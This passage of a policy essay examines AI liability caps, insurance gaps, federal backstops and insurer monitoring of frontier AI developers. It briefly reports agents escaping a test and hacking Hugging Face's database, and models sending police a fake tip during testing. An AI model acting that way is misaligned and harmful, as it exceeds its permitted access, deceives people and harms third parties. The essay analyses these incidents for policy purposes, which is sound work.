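Lobbying is more revealing, because it takes effort and political capital. OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444, which would excuse developers from most damages for the largest disasters. OpenAI and Anthropic also both endorsed a separate Illinois law requiring outside safety audits, which the governor signed in July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). OpenAI was willing to accept audits but still wanted protection from damages, which suggests it thought the protection had some value.

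Anthropic's lobbying is harder to interpret. In a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California safety bill, it asked legislators to remove enforcement that applied before any harm had occurred and to concentrate on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. Anthropic may have preferred liability because it works well, or because the company would have to pay only after a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. By October 2026, Anthropic was asking Congress for rules that apply before harm occurs. According to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026), its draft would require testing and outside evaluation, and would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage.

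Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the labs asked for a liability shield in September 2026, but it is not clear that they did. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints a post from the same week in which Senator Josh Hawley described their request as an exemption from antitrust law. Such an exemption might let competitors agree to slow down together, and it would not affect victims' claims. Even if Bessent is right, a company can want a liability shield to protect its money without intending to change its safety tests.

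Incidents have also led companies to change their positions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Embarrassment, the threat of stricter rules and the possibility of a lawsuit all gave OpenAI a reason to do this, so it's impossible to tell from this episode which one mattered.

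The clearest example of outsiders changing a release involved export controls rather than damages. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, according to a video summary published with Zimmermann's article. Few if any developers have publicly said they delayed a frontier model for fear of being sued.

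### The argument that liability hardly matters

Skeptics can attribute that absence to competition. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for its model GPT-4o into a week to launch it in May 2024, ahead of a Google announcement. If the allegation is true, the chance of a lawsuit did not stop OpenAI from shortening the tests.

Founders' beliefs may matter even more. Pringle reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at up to 10 percent. Someone who builds AI while believing this has presumably decided that being at the frontier is better than leaving it to others. Damages have little bearing on that decision, and extinction would leave nobody to sue. Trout answers that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the chance of the largest ones, to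 the extent that both have the same causes. For example, a developer that secures its model against thieves because it fears a $50 billion judgment also makes extinction a little less likely.

Even with a cap on liability, developers would have a reputational reason to be careful, because customers would leave a company that caused a disaster. Trout points out that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would also damage the reputations of that company's competitors, and the company has no financial reason to consider that harm.

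In research on industrial pollution cited by Akey and Appel, Shapira and Zingales argue that companies are aware of their legal exposure but are not necessarily deterred by it. A manager who expects to leave before the lawsuits arrive may see them as somebody else's problem.

Trout accepts much of this. He thinks competition and overconfidence do more than a shortage of assets to make frontier developers less careful than they should be. But he thinks liability still makes them more careful, so a cap on liability could make a developer that is already far too careless even more careless.

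As a rough example, suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes in $5.6 billion a month, about what Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, and could halve its yearly chance of disaster by testing a new model for another month. On the earlier invented odds, the testing would save it $860 million in expected damages without a cap and $75 million with a $15 billion cap. If the delay cost it 10 percent of a month's revenue, or $560 million, it would do the extra testing without the cap but launch immediately with it. If competition were fiercer and the delay cost 20 percent, or $1.12 billion, it would launch immediately with or without the cap.

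Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the managers think a disaster is only a tenth as likely as it really is, they value the extra testing at $86 million without a cap and $7.5 million with one. They would skip the month of testing either way. But a $50 million security upgrade that did as much to prevent a disaster would seem worthwhile only without the cap. Liability probably has its greatest effect on cheap precautions like this, which the press and other outsiders are unlikely to notice.

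Trout's reply still depends on someone in the company making the comparison. Founders who never consider a disaster see no value in the upgrade, with or without a cap. Trout hopes insurers would make the comparison for them and charge accordingly.

### The administration's reliance on lawsuits

In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration rejected new safety rules and relied on the threat of liability instead. Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face hack. In late September, leading developers signed an accord on outside auditors and safety precautions. It is not binding, though Trump called it "morally binding." Days later the FTC raised the prospect of legal action over unsafe AI products. The president's AI task force issued its own warning on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing.

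Existing law may be too weak to hold anyone responsible for what an AI agent does on its own. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Prosecutors can charge an employee who breaks into a competitor's database, but if an agent does it without instructions, there may be no person who intended the crime. Gabriel Weil, who supports strict liability, warned that nobody might be legally responsible when an agent does something a person would be prosecuted for.

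Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether developers have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to any harm. Trout adds that when a disaster arises from many companies' agents interacting, such as a crash caused by thousands of trading agents, victims may be unable to show which developer caused it.

Two proposals in Congress would remove some of these doubts. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. A company could escape liability by showing that its limits were reasonable, so courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

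Marcus supports holding developers liable but objects to people who use liability as an argument against regulation. He quoted a post in which the investor Mark Cuban asked whom people trust to pass new AI laws or work out how the old ones apply. Safety rules would help plaintiffs in negligence cases. If the law required a developer to test whether a model could help make a pathogen, and the developer skipped the test, a victim could prove carelessness much more easily. Without such rules, a developer has to guess what precautions a jury will expect years later, and an optimistic developer will assume that few are needed.

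The administration later partly reversed its position. At a White House meeting on November 12, task force officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least the next 12 months so that companies would report them. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) described this as a turnaround from the earlier threats. The advice concerned agency penalties and would not stop a hospital from suing, so it is not the kind of liability cap that matters for a backstop.

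Incident reporting could affect private lawsuits, depending on whether the reports are public. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became substantially more likely when reports about medical device problems were publicly available. For two decades, the Food and Drug Administration also collected some reports in a database closed to the public, and problems reported there did not lead to lawsuits in the same way. If AI companies report incidents to agencies in confidence, the government may learn more while victims learn nothing. Publishing the reports would help victims sue, but it would also give companies a reason again not to report incidents.

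### Evidence that could settle the question

To learn whether a liability cap has made developers less careful, researchers have to look at the safety work companies do before anything goes wrong. Counting accidents won't show it, because a researcher would need to observe roughly 4,000 disasters to distinguish a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster from a 1.09 percent chance with reasonable confidence.

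Comparing states with different laws is unlikely to work, because developers generally release one model for the whole country. A law like SB 3444 would allow a better comparison, between different dangers at the same company. It shields developers from liability only for the largest disasters, so it would weaken their incentive to prevent engineered pandemics but not to prevent bad medical advice. Researchers could compare the hours a developer spent testing for each danger, and how often the results delayed a release, before and after the law. If work on the largest dangers fell behind work on the others at several developers, and fell furthest behind at those rich enough to benefit from the shield, that would be strong evidence that liability had been making them careful.

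Share prices could add some evidence now that Anthropic is publicly traded. If its shares jumped when a liability cap passed a key vote, the jump would reflect how much investors thought the cap was worth, as it did with the polluters' parent companies. But we couldn't infer from it whether the company would test its models any less.

Internal records would be more direct evidence. Ontario Hydro's memo showed managers weighing the cost of safety, and a lawsuit could uncover similar discussions at an AI company. The most useful records would be drafts of release decisions that include an estimate of damages, and records of what managers did when the estimate changed. If lawyers at several developers had never supplied such an estimate, it would be hard to argue that a cap on damages had changed the decisions.

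## Whether lack of insurance is holding back frontier development

Missing insurance has probably slowed some businesses that use AI, but there is little sign that it has slowed the companies that train frontier models. A backstop can speed up development by making insurance available only if the lack of insurance is slowing development now. (A liability cap could still speed it up a little by making capital cheaper.)

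### The cover that businesses are losing

Most businesses have had some AI insurance without asking for it. Insurers wrote their standard policies before generative AI spread, and a policy that doesn't mention AI will generally pay for a covered loss even if an AI system caused it. Insurers call this silent cover and haven't charged for it.

Insurers are now preparing to withdraw cover for AI losses. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI, and the one for general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a business could lose its cover because the other side's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint.

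But an approved exclusion doesn't reduce coverage until the insurer puts it into a policy. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the law* reports that most large insurers have adopted the standard wording or something broader. But AIG had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*, and CSIS expected such exclusions to become normal only at the next round of renewals. The 80 percent figure therefore measures what insurers are allowed to do, and nobody seems to know how many businesses have lost cover.

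Businesses that do lose AI cover can buy specialist policies, but the limits are low. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Some policies also exclude the customers who need them most. AXA XL's AI cover is for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not those that use outside services such as ChatGPT.

The gap in insurance coverage for AI is easy to exaggerate. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, includes a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of policy. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded. CSIS calls the table a map of what insurers don't cover, but a business needs only one policy to pay for a given loss. If an AI hiring tool discriminates against applicants, an employment practices policy can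 pay even though the cyber policy won't. Coverage has real gaps where all eight kinds of policy exclude a risk, as they do for some AI risks.

### Why insurers find AI hard to cover

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI, and CSIS relies on the result but reports it inconsistently. In one place it lists loss frequency among the three criteria that AI fails outright, and in another it lists average loss instead. The Geneva Association's own summary supports the second version. It gives the main problems as maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry, meaning the customer knows more about the risk than the insurer does.

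The maximum loss is a problem for insurers because many customers depend on the same few models. An insurer can easily pay one client $5 million after an AI error. If one faulty model causes the same loss for 10,000 of its clients, the insurer owes $50 billion.

The average loss is hard to price because AI losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Information asymmetry also makes pricing harder, since the businesses most eager to buy cover may be the ones using AI most carelessly. The Geneva Association found some sign of this, as companies that had already suffered a serious AI incident tended to be more interested in insurance.

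A backstop would deal only with the first of these problems. It could pay when all 10,000 clients claimed at once, but the insurer still wouldn't know what a typical claim costs or which clients are careless. CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental problem and proposes licensed private auditors to address it.

### Whether businesses have slowed down

CSIS argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. The evidence doesn't fully support this claim. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. But a hospital that fears its AI agent will order the wrong drug might wait even with full insurance.

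The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who help buy corporate insurance in six countries, and about nine in ten wanted cover for generative AI. More than two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums to get it. People whose job is buying insurance may value it more than their bosses do. Interest was strongest in the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in using generative AI, so many of the companies that wanted cover had presumably started using the technology without it.

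Use of AI has kept growing. According to figures cited by Insurance Portal, 33 percent of businesses used generative AI in 2023, 65 percent in early 2024 and 71 percent in 2025. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025. At Lloyd's, the London insurance market, 86 percent of underwriters expected their customers to use more AI over the next two to three years.

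Those growth figures all predate the new exclusions, so they can't show how businesses will respond to losing cover. Some states have approved the exclusions much more readily than others, so researchers could now run a better test by comparing AI spending at similar businesses in different states, before and after their policies came up for renewal. If insurance matters as much as CSIS believes, spending should grow more slowly where the exclusions apply, especially at small companies that couldn't survive a large uninsured loss.

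### Whether the market will fill the gap by itself

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey (2026), two leading scholars of insurance law, predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted." They argue that silent cover, meaning policies that cover AI losses without mentioning AI, already exists, and that policies written for AI will grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing into a $16.6 billion American business. They would also treat each kind of harm separately. Insurers might struggle to cover defamation by chatbots, for example, but that would be no reason to stop covering physical injuries caused by AI systems.

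The first part of this argument depends on silent cover, which insurers are trying to remove and which may be patchy where it remains. In *Artificial Insurance*, Kenneally (2026) examined existing policies and concluded that even the most relevant cyber and technology cover leaves organizations exposed to significant harms from AI.

CSIS concedes that the growth of specialist policies gives Abraham and Sharkey some support. It replies that three of its four recommendations would only improve information and auditing, which would bring the market they expect years sooner. The fourth is the backstop, which CSIS says would never trigger if they are right. It also doubts that AI can follow the cyber precedent. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that use the same software, whereas a defect in a popular model could hurt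 thousands of businesses at once. (The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS also mentions, is an example of ordinary software doing just that.)

The 20 years support Abraham and Sharkey's argument more than CSIS acknowledges. Businesses put their sales, records and payments online during that period, when cyber cover was thin and misunderstanding a policy was often expensive. Patchy insurance may have made some of them cautious, but it plainly didn't stop the internet from growing, and the same could be true of AI.

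Their prediction is much weaker evidence about whether anyone will insure a $100 billion disaster, because insurers can sell millions of ordinary policies and still refuse the largest risks. Trout and colleagues, for example, think businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards, but they suggest that insurers exclude failures at the big model providers for now. An insurer that did so could cover a client's own mistakes without government help, but the client would still be exposed to the kind of disaster a backstop is meant to cover.

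### How frontier developers manage without insurance

OpenAI's cover of up to $300 million, which the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025, came through the broker Aon. Kevin Kalinich, an Aon executive, said at the time that the insurance industry did not have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models. OpenAI has since raised $133 billion, more than 400 times the cover.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows how investors' money can take the place of insurance. CSIS says the company agreed to pay from its own balance sheet, but Sellers reports only that insurance didn't cover the full amount, so insurers may have paid part. Even paying all of it would have used only about 1 percent of Anthropic's cash.

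Both companies have also reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns and uses to insure itself. If OpenAI's captive paid a $1 billion claim, OpenAI's owners would still lose $1 billion, unless the captive had passed some of the risk to a reinsurer. A captive therefore does little by itself to protect a developer from ruin, but it lets the company put money aside for accidents and gives it access to the reinsurance market. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for cyber and other liabilities since the 2010s.

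Captives are also spreading to data centers. Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel ‘Explosive’ Growth*, reports that more than 6,000 captives worldwide collect about $240 billion in premiums. An executive at the broker Marsh told Naik that he expected "explosive growth" in their use for data centers, many of which are larger than anything traditional insurers have covered. International Business Times' *AI Data Centers Are Too Big to Insure* (2026) reports that the biggest operators may bypass ordinary insurers entirely. A company that can't buy enough insurance may therefore still build its data center.

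The clearest test of whether investors care about gaps in insurance came in late 2026. In an October 26 filing, Anthropic warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The company also disclosed that some of its promises to cover other people's losses have no upper limit. Investors still bought $81.3 billion of its shares the following month, perhaps partly because their liability is limited.

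Anthropic has not acted as if it were waiting for insurance. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, and reportedly $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. In April it unveiled Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and by June it had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mowshowitz thinks it will need more computing power than the roughly $800 billion worth it has already promised to buy.

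Growth this fast makes it hard to believe that a lack of insurance is the main thing holding Anthropic back, though the company might have grown even faster with better cover.

### Who could stop a frontier project

A lack of insurance can stop an activity if someone with the power to block it requires coverage. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply. The effect was milder for American builders after September 11, when some large projects stalled because they couldn't get terrorism insurance.

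If frontier developers were in the same position, some would be delaying training runs while they looked for insurance. Lenders would be withholding money, or directors would be resigning because they could not get cover against lawsuits. There seems to be no public example of a lender, customer or director stopping a frontier model for this reason.

Lenders have the most obvious motive to insist on insurance, because a fire or tornado could destroy the data center that secures their loan. Naik notes that companies are building many of these centers where land is cheap but the weather is dangerous. A shortage of property insurance could therefore delay the data centers that developers need for computing power. But a backstop for harm done by AI models wouldn't cover fire or tornado damage to a data center, so it wouldn't prevent this delay.

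Customers often refuse to deal with suppliers that can't prove they have insurance. But customers have less leverage over frontier developers because there are so few to choose from, and CSIS reports that large companies accept terms from them that they would refuse from any other kind of supplier. OpenAI's standard contract limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a hospital that paid $2 million in that period and lost $50 million could recover at most $2 million.

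Anthropic's filing disclosed that insuring its directors and officers was becoming more expensive. The company is rich enough to pay more, and the higher price means that at least one insurer is still selling the cover.

When frontier projects have slowed down, companies and officials have given reasons other than a lack of insurance. At the end of November, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and wanted mandatory checks on AI. Anthropic had already said in its filing that it might delay or cancel a release if its evaluations showed that more testing was needed. In June, the government temporarily withdrew Anthropic's two most advanced models over export controls.

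Lack of insurance may still have stopped projects nobody heard about, most likely at smaller companies. A start-up that can't show a hospital proof of insurance may lose the contract to Google, which the hospital knows could pay for any harm. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, evidently thought insurance was worth some trouble, because it bought a policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose customers must first pass an audit. A backstop that made such policies easier to buy might therefore help smaller companies more than the leading ones.

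A lack of insurance would hold back development much more if Congress made insurance compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. Suppose the law required $50 billion of cover before a company could train a frontier model, but private insurers would sell only $20 billion. Training would have to stop until somebody supplied the other $30 billion. If the government supplied it, the backstop would allow development to continue, much as Price-Anderson allowed utilities to build reactors. So a backstop might speed up development a great deal if insurance were required, though it might add little speed under today's law.

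### The effect on developers' revenue

A lack of insurance could also slow frontier development indirectly. If businesses buy less AI because they can't insure it, developers earn less and have less to spend on training.

To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose a quarter of the 60 percent of businesses that have slowed down would speed up if they could get insurance, and would then buy 20 percent more AI. Total business spending on AI would rise by 3 percent, assuming these businesses now spend as much on AI as other businesses do on average. For a company earning about $67 billion a year, which is Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that would be worth about $2 billion a year. Business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025, and at that pace it would grow by 3 percent in about eight days.

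The effect would be larger if exclusions became nearly universal. If a third of customers halved their spending, the same company would lose about $11 billion a year. It has enough cash to survive that, but investors might then provide less money for the next generation of models. The indirect route could therefore matter more in 2027 or 2028 than now.

A backstop wouldn't automatically bring those customers back. Under the CSIS plan, the federal government would pay only after private insurance and an industry-wide pool had run out, so a shop whose AI agent paid out $40,000 in mistaken refunds would get nothing. The shop would benefit only if the backstop led its insurer to cover ordinary AI mistakes again. The insurer might agree, since it would no longer have to worry about 10,000 clients claiming at once. But it might still refuse because it couldn't tell how carefully the shop used its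 agent.

This extra adoption doesn't require a liability cap, since the government could back the shop's insurer without limiting what the developer owes. Critics who mainly fear careless developers should find that fairly acceptable, but those who think AI is already spreading too fast may not, because the same faulty update would reach more hospitals and banks.

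## Whether a public layer weakens private insurers' monitoring

If the government agrees to pay the largest AI losses, private insurers may have less reason to check how carefully the developers they insure work. This could weaken safety even if the backstop didn't cap what developers owe. But a backstop can only displace monitoring that insurers would otherwise have done, and they might never have covered the largest losses.

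### How insurers reduce harm

Insurers can charge careful customers less, inspect them, set conditions, turn away the worst, and refuse to pay customers who broke the terms. They also fund research that no single customer would pay for. According to Trout, American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and they lobbied to make airbags compulsory. He also cites a study in which drivers who let their insurers monitor them were safer to begin with and became 30 percent safer.

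Insurance also creates moral hazard, so Trout asks whether insurers' efforts prevent more harm than their coverage causes. The answer varies. He finds, for example, that environmental insurance sometimes makes small, frequent pollution worse but seems to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks. People in the industry also told him that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies above about $100 million.

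Trout expects the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds such as the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. A careless oil company pays the same tax per barrel as a careful one, and the fund's purpose is to compensate victims rather than inspect companies.

### What an inspection is worth to an insurer

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, and an insurer covers the first $500 million. If inspections would halve that chance, the insurer's yearly saving is

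(p − p′) × min(L, M)

where p and p′ are the chances of disaster before and after the inspections, L is the damage and M is the policy limit. The insurer saves half a percent of $500 million, or $2.5 million a year. It saves the same amount whether the disaster would cost $500 million or $50 billion, because it never pays more than its limit.

Suppose the chance of a $50 billion AI disaster is 1 percent a year. Halving that chance is worth $250 million a year to society, but it saves an insurer with a $500 million limit only $2.5 million a year, which might pay for eight or ten specialists. The insurer will therefore pass up many inspections that are worth doing for society. It also gains nothing from a safeguard that would only reduce the damage from $50 billion to $5 billion, because it would pay its full limit either way.

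A public layer that starts at $500 million changes none of this if private insurers would have stopped there anyway. But if they would have sold $20 billion of cover, the same inspections would have saved them $100 million a year, and the public layer reduces that saving by $97.5 million. A public layer therefore weakens monitoring only by crowding out private cover, which means replacing cover that insurers would otherwise have sold.

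Private insurance moves some of the incentive to prevent a disaster from the developer to its insurer. A developer rich enough to pay for the whole $50 billion disaster would save an average of $250 million a year by halving the chance of it. If it buys the $500 million policy, it saves $247.5 million and its insurer saves $2.5 million. Trout's test is whether the insurer would make better use of that $2.5 million incentive than the developer. He thinks it often would, since insurers aren't racing to release models and have more experience with rare disasters. When the government takes over a layer, that layer's incentive moves to the Treasury, where it does no good unless officials inspect the developer or charge it according to its risk.

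A public layer could increase monitoring of businesses that use AI. If their insurers no longer had to fear thousands of claims at once, some might cover AI again and start asking these businesses how they use it.

### Terrorism reinsurance since 2002

The federal terrorism program is a good place to look for these effects because it gives insurers free reinsurance, covering part of the industry's losses up to $100 billion. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther (2017), in *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*, credit it with making terrorism cover widely available and affordable, but note that no devastating attack has tested it.

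The evidence of moral hazard that Trout and colleagues cite against the program comes from *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (2011). Michel-Kerjan and Raschky compared terrorism insurance, which the government reinsures, with property insurance, which it doesn't, using policies bought by hundreds of companies. They found that insurers had spread their terrorism risks much less widely than their property risks, which they call "tentative evidence for moral hazard."

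The finding is about which risks insurers chose to hold. It doesn't show that landlords hired fewer guards or that insurers inspected fewer buildings. The two kinds of insurance also differ in other ways. For example, demand for terrorism cover is probably highest among companies in a few big cities, which would concentrate the risk even without federal help.

The study still points to a danger for AI. An insurer might sell cover to 10,000 businesses that all depend on the same model if the government would pay when that model failed. Without a backstop, the insurer would have more reason to limit its exposure to any one model, or to ask customers what they would do if the model went down.

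In *How Does the Corporate World Cope with Mega-Terrorism?*, Michel-Kerjan and Pedell (2006) found that the average American company paid less than half as much as German companies for roughly comparable terrorism cover, although many people considered the United States the most likely target. They asked whether American cover was drastically underpriced. Brookings (2016) warns that when premiums are too low, private insurers eventually leave the market and property owners do less to protect themselves.

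However, in *Government Intervention through an Implicit Federal Backstop*, Eckles and Hilliard (2015) looked for reckless pricing after the 2008 financial rescue. They suspected that insurers would use the implied guarantee to undercut competitors, but found no sign of this in prices.

The terrorism program has also added some risk assessment through an annual exercise. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter 2026) proposes copying that exercise for AI. Trout thinks such exercises are especially valuable because insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have imagined but ruinously bad at pricing those they haven't.

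### Disaster aid and flood insurance

People who expect government help may also buy less insurance, which leaves insurers with less at stake. *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2013) tested whether people buy less insurance in this way, using flood insurance in Florida from 2000 to 2009.

The study looked at differences in disaster aid that came from politics, which could show how aid affects flood insurance. Washington gives more aid in election years and to politically important areas, and an election shouldn't otherwise affect how much flood insurance people want. Simply comparing places that received a lot of aid with places that received little wouldn't have worked, because well-insured places need less aid.

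Each extra $1,000 in the average grant reduced the average policy's cover by between $5,322 and $6,350. Cover fell by nearly $18,700 where grants were largest and rose by more than $20,500 where they were smallest, perhaps because people there had learned how little the government would give them. The number of policies didn't fall, but some people had to buy insurance as a condition of receiving aid. Low-interest government loans had no effect on how much insurance people bought.

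Other studies have conflicting findings on whether federal disaster aid reduces the number of flood insurance policies. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that federal grants for cleanup and public infrastructure reduced the share of households with flood insurance. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* reports that counties had 5.2 percent more policies in the year after a federal payout.

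These flood insurance studies don't show that public money displaces private inspectors, because a federal program provides nearly all household flood insurance. They also concern victims, so they offer little evidence about how a developer that caused the damage would behave. A hospital that expected a grant after an AI disaster might well buy less coverage, but the developer might respond differently. The result for loans is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people treat help they must repay as a poor substitute for insurance. A developer that had to reimburse the government might see it the same way.

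### Nuclear insurers and Three Mile Island

Nuclear insurers have done a good deal of monitoring while public or industry money covered losses above their limits. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool through which private insurers cover reactor operators' liability, employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants regularly. Their findings affect each plant's premium.

In the 1970s insurers also seem to have understood the danger better than the government did. They expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout says was roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

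After the Three Mile Island accident, reactor owners did much more to monitor one another. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams review how each plant is run. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover damage to their plants and lost income. The mutual requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's reviews when it sets premiums, so a bad review can make an owner's insurance more expensive. The blogger Aashish Reddy argues that INPO emerged partly because each owner could be required to help pay for another's accident.

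Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurers. The owners also cared about the mutual in large part because losing a plant is enormously expensive. AI developers have less of their own property at stake, so a mutual for them would have to rely on liability.

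The nuclear scheme appears to have crowded out some private liability cover. The amount insurers provide has grown about eightfold since 1957, while consumer prices have risen more than elevenfold, so the cover has shrunk in real terms. Koplow's comparison with property insurance suggests that insurers could have sold more liability cover if owners had needed it. For large reactors, though, other reactor owners now cover losses above the insurers' limit, so they have reason to monitor each other. A federal layer would not have the same benefit unless the government did the monitoring itself.

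### Whether there is monitoring to lose

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will make AI companies safer, because they found that cyber insurers did little to improve their customers' security. Insurers struggled to judge how secure a particular company was. After a breach, some supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing what they found, because a written account of the company's mistakes could help people sue it. As a result, the company learned less about how to prevent the next breach.

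Trout accepts that this happens but thinks cyber insurers have improved. They once relied on long annual questionnaires, but many now scan customers' systems continuously. They have also agreed to require protections, including a second proof of identity at login and software that detects intruders on employees' computers. Laws that force companies to disclose breaches have made breaches harder to hide.

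Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that insurers charge enough overall. But insurers can profit by raising prices or excluding the worst losses, so profit is weak evidence that their customers are safer. The new security requirements are better evidence. They show that insurers can make careless companies meet a minimum standard, though not that they can make a leading company safer than it already is.

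AI insurance is at an earlier stage, and insurers have often responded to AI risk by excluding it, as CSIS describes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to find out who supervises customers' AI agents, test the agents and pay people to attack them. Many underwriters seem to look less closely. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

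Some insurers do set conditions, such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's audit. QBE sells cover for fines under the European Union's AI Act only to customers that can show they follow the act's governance rules, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Such checks are more believable because the insurer has to pay for the losses it covers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to plans for private verifiers, like those in the Ohio bill, because a verifier that approves a dangerous model doesn't pay for the damage.

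Most of these checks apply to businesses that use AI. Inspecting a frontier developer is harder, because a proper examination may require deep access to the model, and developers worry about theft and trade secrets. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government give insurers summary scores, which no private evaluator could produce, from classified tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A backstop that came with those scores might improve insurers' monitoring.

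Private insurers currently do little monitoring of frontier developers, so a backstop could not weaken it much. At the odds used earlier, halving OpenAI's risk would save the insurers providing its roughly $300 million of cover about $1.5 million a year, which gives them little reason to monitor it closely. The greater danger is that public money would prevent stronger private monitoring from developing.

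### A mutual owned by the developers

In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani, who all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, published the most ambitious plan for such a monitor, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They proposed that frontier developers form a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review its members' accidents and pay for shared research. They argue that lawsuits are a poor way to learn from accidents because most end in settlements written by lawyers rather than an expert account of what went wrong.

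Less than a week later, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies were planning a different kind of body, modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. Such a body could write the same standards as a mutual, but it wouldn't lose money if it approved a careless member. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* warns that self-regulation without real authority can turn into a trade association "with impressive rhetoric."

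Suppose five developers owned equal shares of a mutual insurer that covered the first $20 billion of damage any of them caused. Halving one member's 1 percent annual chance of causing at least that much damage would save the mutual an average of $100 million a year. Of that, $80 million would belong to the other four, which would give them a strong reason to send inspectors into their competitor's offices.

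An AI developer might not want a mutual insurer it shares with competitors to monitor it. But many of the largest American law firms insure one another despite competing (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Federal law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, but not the ban on boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily shut out a rival.

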